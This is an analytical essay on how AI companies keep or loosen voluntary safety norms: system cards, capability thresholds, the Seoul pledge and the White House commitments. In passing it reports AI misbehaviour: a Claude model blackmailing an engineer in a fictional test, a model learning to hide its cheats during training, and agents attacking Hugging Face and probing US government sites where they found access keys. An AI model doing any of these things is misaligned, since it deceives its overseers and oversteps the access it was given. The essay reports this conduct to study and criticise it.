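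OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April and told TechCrunch that it would publish no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Anthropic had made a similar distinction in 2023. *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* explains that Claude 2.1 got an appendix instead of a new card because it was not a new base model. The appendix included updated honesty tests, whereas OpenAI published nothing comparable at launch. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that system cards were the industry's main tool for describing safety tests.

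The exemption had some logic because OpenAI's o3, released two days later with a card, was a stronger model, but a less capable model can still have faults of its own. Within days, the researcher Owain Evans reported that versions of GPT-4.1 trained further on insecure code gave harmful answers more often than similarly trained versions of GPT-4o. In May OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a web page of safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1, but still did not publish a card for it.

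xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The day before, the Grok chatbot had produced antisemitic posts and praised Adolf Hitler, after an update that had relaxed its safety filters, according to Stanford HAI. The new model came without a card. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release, with results on refusing harmful requests, on deception, and on knowledge useful for biological weapons and hacking.

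Some of the sharpest criticism of xAI came from employees of its rivals. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and wrote that it broke with other major developers' practices, though he admitted that those had problems too. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". They could appeal to a shared expectation only because one existed, even if they also enjoyed criticising a competitor. Lewis took this kind of reproach as a sign that a convention had become a norm.

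Google and xAI stopped following the norm and later resumed, and Google's first card was also thin. OpenAI stopped following it for one class of models, under a condition it had chosen itself. In the two-company example, a breach like this leads the rival to stop cooperating as well, but no major developer gave up publishing cards in response to these lapses, probably because it would have gained little by stopping. Once a company has run the tests, publishing the results takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment, but it need not delay the release by much. The late cards are therefore harder to excuse, because either the tests were not ready to publish or nobody thought publishing them was urgent.

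### The record since the lapses

Later releases followed the norm more closely. OpenAI published a card with GPT-5 on its release day in August 2025. Google did the same for Gemini 3 Pro that November, as did Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI for Grok 4.1. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and published a long card for Mythos Preview, even though it was not selling the model to the public. By then companies were no longer acting entirely by choice, because California has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model since January 2026.

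The leading companies have mostly added more to their cards over time. Google's 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon disclosed the training run in which a model seems to have learned to stop mentioning its cheats. OpenAI's card for the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes three sets of filters, which check the user's text, any uploaded picture and the finished image. Companies publish less about smaller updates. OpenAI covered GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in short supplements to the GPT-5 card.

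In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B- each, and the other six companies a D+ or lower. This grade is a loose guide to the quality of cards, because it also covers things like incident reports and lobbying. But DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai also failed on risk assessment, where reviewers looked at the tests themselves. xAI had started publishing cards on time, but it got a D- on risk assessment, and the institute wrote that the company's evaluations had "gaping holes".

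Outside researchers can sometimes get a company to add information it left out. DeepSeek's original paper on its R1 model, released in January 2025, focused on capabilities. DeepSeek added safety information in response to reviewers' comments before *Nature* published a revised version that September.

### What the transparency scores measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measure, scoring each company on 100 points of disclosure. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it afterwards. One point depends on whether the developer tests for risks before release and publishes the results when the model is released, which is close to the norm that Google and xAI broke.

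The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The drop overstates the decline in transparency. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's website, the researchers changed the questions and raised the standard for several of them. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. These four companies averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

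Individual companies' scores fell by very different amounts. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, which the stricter questions might explain. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. In some cases the researchers identified information that a company had stopped disclosing. For example, AI21 disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

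The score also depends on how much effort a company puts into taking part. For the 2025 scores, seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers compiled the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's list. The companies that submitted reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Anthropic did not submit one but still scored 46, more than OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Meta, which all did. In 2024, when the researchers first asked for such reports, companies published new information on about 17 of the 100 points on average, so much of that year's improvement came from the researchers' request.

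The index covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for documentation before they buy. The researchers also found that, with two exceptions, Anthropic disclosed everything OpenAI did, and more. The overlap could come from copying, but two companies selling similar products could also disclose similar things independently.

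### Publicity, or a way to check other promises?

One could conclude from these figures that companies publish cards because they are cheap and look good. The original proposal let firms leave out whatever was proprietary, and companies still reveal least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* warns that weak cards make safety language "too fluent", so that readers become confident without seeing the evidence. A long card can do this just as easily, because few people will read 200 pages.

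Some disclosures are hard to explain as publicity, however. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model had tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario. It also reported that an outside tester, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version. Both became news stories. The advice against release is harder to explain as publicity than the blackmail, which could have helped sell the model by making it seem dangerously clever.

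Cards have also helped outsiders check other promises. Critics could read Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and see that it did not mention the company's safety framework. The Future of Life Institute uses cards as evidence for its grades. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* awarded the company a point for describing how it acquires data, based on the Claude 4 system card. Without cards, outsiders would have to rely on leaks to learn whether a company had tested for the dangers it promised to test for.

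The two explanations are compatible. Nearly every leading company publishes something on release day because publishing takes little effort and an omission is quickly noticed. That does not explain why Anthropic publishes more than it has to, which Stanford HAI would attribute to how much each company prioritizes transparency.

Outsiders can still check only a limited amount. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for others to repeat their tests, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Readers can therefore usually learn from a card that a company tested for a danger, but they have to trust the company about the result.

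## Capability thresholds: one company's policy, its copies and the Seoul pledge

A company that sets a capability threshold decides in advance how it will respond to a worrying test result. It names a dangerous ability, chooses tests for it, and writes down which safeguards it will add, or which work it will stop, if a model turns out to have it. These rules make up the company's frontier safety framework.

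### A threshold at work

In summer 2026 OpenAI publicly took its Astra model through each of these steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical levels in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development, because it could do serious harm from inside the company.

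In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's policy for such a model was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not yet written in 2025.

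On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Because of this uncertainty, it paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

Astra later scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, during which Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then directed it to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first Critical model.

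In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

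OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the results, wrote the missing standard and decided that it had met that standard. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but nobody outside the company can say whether a 91.5 percent refusal rate backed by further filters does so. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had already objected that it was unclear how much assurance would be enough.

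A model can also cross a capability threshold between two rounds of testing. To guard against this, Anthropic's first policy called for a new round whenever a model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It also called for warning levels low enough that a model would need about six times as much effective compute to get from the warning level to the dangerous ability. A model that narrowly missed the warning level could then grow fourfold before its next test and still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because it could not predict abilities that precisely.

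### From Anthropic to its rivals

| Date | Who published | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Advice from METR |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Anthropic's policy, METR's proposal and a British government request |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Both rivals' policies, with the Seoul summit four days away |
| 21 May 2024 | 16 companies sign the Seoul pledge | |
| Summer 2024 | Naver and Magic | The pledge |
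| 3 to 10 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (a draft) | The pledge's deadline |

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general proposal for such policies on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy. But it had already been advising Anthropic, which thanked METR in the policy. The idea therefore came partly from outside the industry, though a company was the first to put it into practice.

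OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed a rival's example, honoured a pledge and responded to a government request. In it, OpenAI credited other organisations with publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", Anthropic's and METR's term, and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. OpenAI also presented the framework as a way of meeting its White House commitments of July 2023. Before the Bletchley summit that autumn, the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including how they would handle more capable models.

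When it announced a later revision, Anthropic (2026) claimed that its policy had led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones "within a few months". Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. The account is convincing for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months and published its framework just before a summit where it would have to promise one anyway.

Companies kept borrowing after the pledge, and not only from Anthropic. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI noted that two of its new internal reports paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Meta had published no such framework until the Seoul deadline approached, so OpenAI, which had not needed the pledge to write a framework, was drawing on one that probably existed because of it.

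By August 2025, a company could adapt a template instead of writing its own safety framework from scratch. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a public-domain template written for an imaginary developer, with blanks to fill in. It draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice, so similar wording in newer frameworks is weak evidence that one company copied another.

### What the Seoul pledge added

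At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which obliged each to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model below the thresholds beyond which it considered a risk intolerable. The pledge made no exception based on what rivals did. But the companies chose their own thresholds, and there was no penalty for ignoring the pledge.

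Nine of the 16 original signatories had published a framework by the day the Paris summit opened: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had published a draft. The other six were not on the list that METR published in March 2025: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Four more companies joined the pledge later. METR's list included two of them, Magic and NVIDIA, but not 01.AI or MiniMax, which brought the total to 12 of the 20 signatories. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still counted 12 in 2026. In July of that year, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish frameworks.

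The dates suggest that the pledge mattered a good deal. Only three companies published a framework in the eight months before Seoul, but six did so in the eight days up to the deadline. Some of them may have been preparing one anyway, but it seems unlikely that they would all have finished in the same week without the pledge. The deadline gave them a clear line of the kind Schelling described, and outsiders could easily see who had missed it. Even so, six of the original signatories apparently let it pass.

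The companies that published only after signing often promised less. xAI's draft applied to unspecified future models. The company said it would finish the document within three months but took until August 2025. One of its release rules, clear but not very demanding, was that a model should lie in fewer than half the cases on a particular honesty test. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision.

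Meta's first framework had the plainest rule, which was to stop development if a model posed a critical risk that Meta could not reduce. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the rule might never apply if a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible.

### The first thresholds companies reached

Anthropic was the first to report breaking its own rules. In an October 2024 review posted on its page of policy versions (2026), it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and replacing some specified tests, which its policy did not clearly allow. It had also left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged the danger minimal, and its new policy allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three.

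Barkett and colleagues proposed checking whether such revisions follow safety findings or competitive pressure. This revision did not clearly follow either. Anthropic said the three-month interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible, but it doubled the interval after missing a deadline by three days. The company did disclose the lapse itself, and few others have published anything comparable.

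The first big test came in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated stricter safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These included filters on users' requests and the model's answers, and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic later called the costs reasonable. The safeguards were ready on the day the model came out, so the public record shows no delay that a rival could have exploited.

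Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting access without safeguards, which was more likely to happen if someone found a way around the filters than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests that Anthropic fitted the standard to the security it had ready. Anthropic kept the norm overall but weakened its security requirements.

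Two months later, in July 2025, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definite evidence that the agent met the definition. Both companies had now chosen to act when they could not rule out a danger. OpenAI may have copied this from Anthropic, or both may have been responding to the same kind of ambiguous test results.

### Promises that depend on rivals

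So far, keeping the norm had meant adding filters and locks. Stopping work would cost far more, and that is the promise companies loosened.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable | On its strictest safeguards: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (February 2026) |
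| OpenAI | Only models scoring "high" or below, after safeguards, "can be developed further" (December 2023) | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | If safeguards were not ready, it might "put on hold further deployment or development" (May 2024) | Its adoption of its own rules "may depend on whether" others adopt similar ones (February 2025) |

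Clauses that let a company loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor's conduct spread much as the frameworks had. Williams and Freund trace Anthropic's clause through its early versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind's clause appeared in February 2025 and OpenAI's in April. No company credited another, but OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had learned from its peers' updated frameworks.

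OpenAI attached conditions to its clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Before relaxing a safeguard, it would confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The promise to announce the adjustment has some value because, in the two-company example, a norm fails more easily when breaches take longer to discover. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the other conditions.

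OpenAI made other changes at the same time, and not all of them loosened the rules. Both versions gave two ways for a model to count as Critical in cybersecurity. In 2023, one of them was to find and exploit unknown flaws across "all software projects", which perhaps no model would ever do. The 2025 version lowered this requirement to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and Astra met it the next year. However, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*) and abolished the Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical reading on the forum LessWrong, conceded that these levels triggered few rules but argued that they had helped people see how far a model had progressed.

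### Why Anthropic gave up its promise

The third major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It has one list of measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and a more ambitious list it recommends to the whole industry. The ASL-3 safeguards remain on the first list. Anthropic had previously presented protection against theft by the best-equipped states as its own obligation, but moved it to the second list.

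Anthropic will still delay a model in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. The most likely situation falls between these two, with several companies close in capability and some of them careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, though it clarified in April that it can pause whenever it sees fit.

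Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its models had come close to some thresholds, but its tests could not show whether the models had crossed them. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, while a long laboratory study gave ambiguous results, and stronger models had appeared by the time it ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, some of the safeguards that future models would need might be impossible for one company to put in place, since the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

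These rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote that if a careful company stops and careless ones do not, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Gan's model only partly supports this. In the model, a promise to slow down collapses, but one lab that kept its word regardless would lower the chance of catastrophe somewhat. However, the model assumes that all labs are equally careful, while Anthropic's argument depends on its being more careful than the others.

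Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, report another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic could be obliged to stop if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, so it had an incentive not to declare this. An episode that February shows how such an incentive could arise. On the 10th, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of being able to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the promise of a written case.

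That timing looks bad for Anthropic, though the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which partly served the same purpose. It also promised a broader Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover models used inside the company if those models pose significant extra risk, and must explain why Anthropic thinks it is right to continue.

Critics thought this was a bad trade. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treated it as a matter of trust, because Anthropic was abandoning a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had not been at the company when it made that commitment. Williams and Freund worried that a risk report would never attract as much attention as a pause. An expensive pause shows that a company believes its own warnings in a way that publishing a worrying report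 and carrying on does not. Williams and Freund also expected other companies to use the revision as an excuse.

They still came to a more favourable view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old promise already contained an exception that many readers had missed and Anthropic had done little to point out. They preferred that the company state honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it would break.

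The revision made the policy more honest, which is a gain, but it also changed the starting point. As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic used to begin from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals fell short. Now it begins from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do so first or if it has a clear lead. As in the two-company example, much depends on what each company expects of the others. If every company waits for strong evidence that the others are being careful, none has to strengthen its safeguards first.

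No rival had forced Anthropic to drop the promise, either. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise before anyone had tested it, because of the disadvantage it expected from keeping it.

### What the Summer 2026 index found

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which covers nine companies, has the broadest comparison of these changes. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as safety frameworks, current harms and governance. The evidence came from public documents available by 3 June and the companies' survey answers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas each knew best. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

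On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies, which had published no full framework, received a D- or an F. The three companies that had published frameworks before Seoul received the highest grades. Starting earlier may have helped them, but they also have some of the largest safety teams, so the grades cannot show that copying produces better frameworks than a pledge does.

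The institute's most important finding for thresholds was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their promises to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. The first three wrote their frameworks before the pledge and Meta wrote one because of it, so the change affected both groups. The finding combines rather different changes. Anthropic withdrew a general promise, while OpenAI kept its halting rule and added a conditional exception.

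The index is a set of expert opinions commissioned by the institute, which wants AI development to slow down and recommends that Anthropic reverse the February revision. The 37 indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence. One of the seven reviewers runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves. This is a reason to treat the letter grades with caution, but it casts little doubt on the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

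### OpenAI stops anyway

Within weeks of the index's publication, OpenAI paused some of its training, which these companies were supposedly no longer promising to do. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI had also put its largest planned run on hold and did not restart it until 28 August.

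OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays". Its new monitoring alone took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it watched. OpenAI also bore the delay alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right, since the agents that had attacked Hugging Face were not its own. A company in OpenAI's position would still be tempted to cite its rivals and carry on, but OpenAI did not use its clause.

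It is less clear how much credit the threshold deserves. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown on Astra as required by the framework. But OpenAI attributed the two-week pause in training to the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra had played no part. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it halted only the work that fell short of its new security rules and continued some training and testing. That was a fair reading of the rule, which covered models that were Critical, while Astra only might have been. The threshold probably did more to delay Astra's release than to stop its training.

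The next pause had no visible connection with a threshold. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. In one case they found access keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Hours later the company announced that it had paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI later dated this pause from 20 September to 1 October and explained that a research model had gained limited internet access.

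Both pauses count as keeping the norm, because OpenAI accepted a delay while a rival kept working. But they came after incidents that had already embarrassed OpenAI and drawn lawmakers' attention, so continuing would have hurt the company too. A threshold is supposed to make a company stop before anything goes wrong, and no company has yet halted all work on a model solely because it reached a threshold.

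The less demanding parts of the norm have lasted much better. Companies still publish frameworks, test for the dangers they list and add safeguards when a model comes close to a threshold. Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections through every revision. Companies now also have legal duties in this area, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet them. In May, OpenAI (2026) presented its document as a way to apply parts of its voluntary framework to the new requirements, and said that some of its internal practices went beyond those requirements. A company can still change such extra practices on its own.

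On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November it required a review each time a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. Checks this early would catch dangers like the July attack sooner than a test before release could, but the company would still judge its own safety argument and could always find it good enough. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from medical device regulation to AI companies' voluntary commitments, and judged the commitments the weakest in design.

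## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

Two American presidents have brokered voluntary commitments on AI safety. Joe Biden's administration announced commitments from seven companies on 21 July 2023, and nine more companies signed later. Donald Trump announced a separate set from six companies on 29 September 2026.

Officials arrange such a pledge by choosing which companies to invite, agreeing on a text with them and announcing it at the White House. Congress doesn't vote and no agency writes rules, so a pledge takes much less time than a law. But the government gains no new power over the companies. If one breaks its pledge, officials can criticise it or threaten to regulate, but they cannot fine it for doing so. Under existing law, though, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business claims, which might include a company's false statement that it was keeping its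 pledge. On the day of the first announcement, Fortune (2023) pointed out that some commitments called for outside oversight of AI systems without specifying who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable.

### The eight commitments of 2023

The table follows the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of September 2023. "Weights" means a model's parameters, and anyone who steals them has the model.

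| What the companies promised | What leading companies already did | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models, using both staff and outsiders | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did this | A list of dangers to cover, including models that copy themselves |
| Share information on risks with one another and with governments | Little beyond publishing papers | A standing forum, and contact with governments |
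| Protect unreleased weights | They guarded them as trade secrets | A programme to detect threats from insiders |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | They did this for ordinary software | Rewards for finding unsafe behaviour in models |
| Help people recognise AI-made pictures and sound | Adobe, Microsoft and others had been developing a labelling standard since 2021 | Labels or watermarks on the output of their own models |
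| Publish reports on new models | They published model cards and system cards | A report for every significant release that the pledge covers |
| Study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | They employed researchers on these subjects | Very little |
| Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | They were already doing so | Very little |

Industry leaders observed that the July commitments matched strategies the seven companies already used, according to a law firm's note in the National Law Review. That is fair for testing and reporting, and it applies even more to the last two promises. Companies would look for uses of AI in medicine and energy without a pledge, because customers pay for them.

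The promises on insider threats, rewards for reporting flaws and information sharing required more of companies, but the White House worded some of them weakly. Companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information. They could meet the promise on rewards by adding AI systems to an existing programme, and the White House did not specify which kinds of flaw the programme had to cover.

### Which models, and for how long

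Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text of the pledge covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. A company whose models were weaker than GPT-4 could sign without having any obligations until it caught up. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Without this change, the pledge might never have applied to a smaller developer such as Cohere.

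Neither version defined "current" or gave a date for the comparison, so the word could mean the best model on the day of signing or the best at the time of each new release. The difference matters for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a system card. Under the first reading, the pledge required a report because GPT-4.1 was stronger than anything available in July 2023. Under the second, it required none because stronger models already existed. OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" fits the second reading.

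The commitments on testing and reporting also applied only to public releases, so a company that used a dangerous model just internally would not have broken either one.

The companies intended their commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not name anyone to decide when that has happened, or set out a procedure for leaving. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but this did not undo the commitments, which were the companies' own.

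### How the signatories scored

Wang and colleagues compared the commitments with what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers each scored all 480 combinations independently. They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, because it is hard to say, for example, when a company has done enough to "advance privacy".

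| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0 percent |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6 percent |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3 percent |

The overall average was 53 percent, although Wang and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives 52. The discrepancy may come from Adobe, whose printed score of 36.7 percent is lower than the group averages imply. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3 percent, and Apple the lowest.

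The gap between the rounds is weak evidence that signing early made a company more careful. Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and they were the six highest scorers, averaging 74.4 percent. The seventh, Inflection, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. It scored 36.7 percent, the same as Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI, which signed two months after it. The large developers had more staff to do the work and write about it, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off.

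Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic had described a programme for detecting insider threats. (The results section also gives an average of 22.9 percent, which cannot be right because with eleven companies on zero and none above two-thirds, the average could not exceed 21 percent.) Companies averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half of them scored zero.

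The companies did best on labelling AI-made content, averaging 92 percent, but some got full marks because they made no pictures or sound that needed a label. The eight companies that made such content averaged 84 percent.

### Silence or breach?

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and the study used no leaks, journalism or outside analysis. A company with excellent security might score zero because it kept the details private to avoid helping attackers. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company had met each of the security indicators, so others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker.

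Some low scores may also reflect commitments that didn't suit the company. The White House used the same eight commitments for firms with very different businesses, including some that largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect.

The scoring could be generous too. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. OpenAI lost no points for staff complaints that tests of GPT-4o were rushed, because the researchers scored only what companies disclosed about themselves. The scores could therefore overstate or understate how well companies behaved.

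They also cannot show what the pledge caused, because the study does not compare the signatories with the same companies before July 2023 or with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, which would help show what they had changed.

### Did the pledge add anything?

The pledge kept existing practices, but companies did not always adopt the details the White House had added to them. All 16 signatories reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, and all but Apple described inappropriate uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every danger on the pledge's list. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signing, reported that Microsoft and Meta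 did not appear to test whether models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

Companies formally kept their promise to reward people for reporting flaws but, in the terms used here, thinned it from the start. Google widened its programme to cover generative AI in October 2023, soon enough after the pledge to suggest a connection. But Transformer found in 2024 that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, and that OpenAI's excluded problems with its models altogether. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, thought that even a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment".

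The pledge is more likely to have increased the exchange of information. It obliged companies to create or join a body for this purpose, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum within a week of signing, though they may already have been planning it. Contact with governments grew more slowly. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing non-public information with the American government in a way that met the researchers' standard, and they did so under their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

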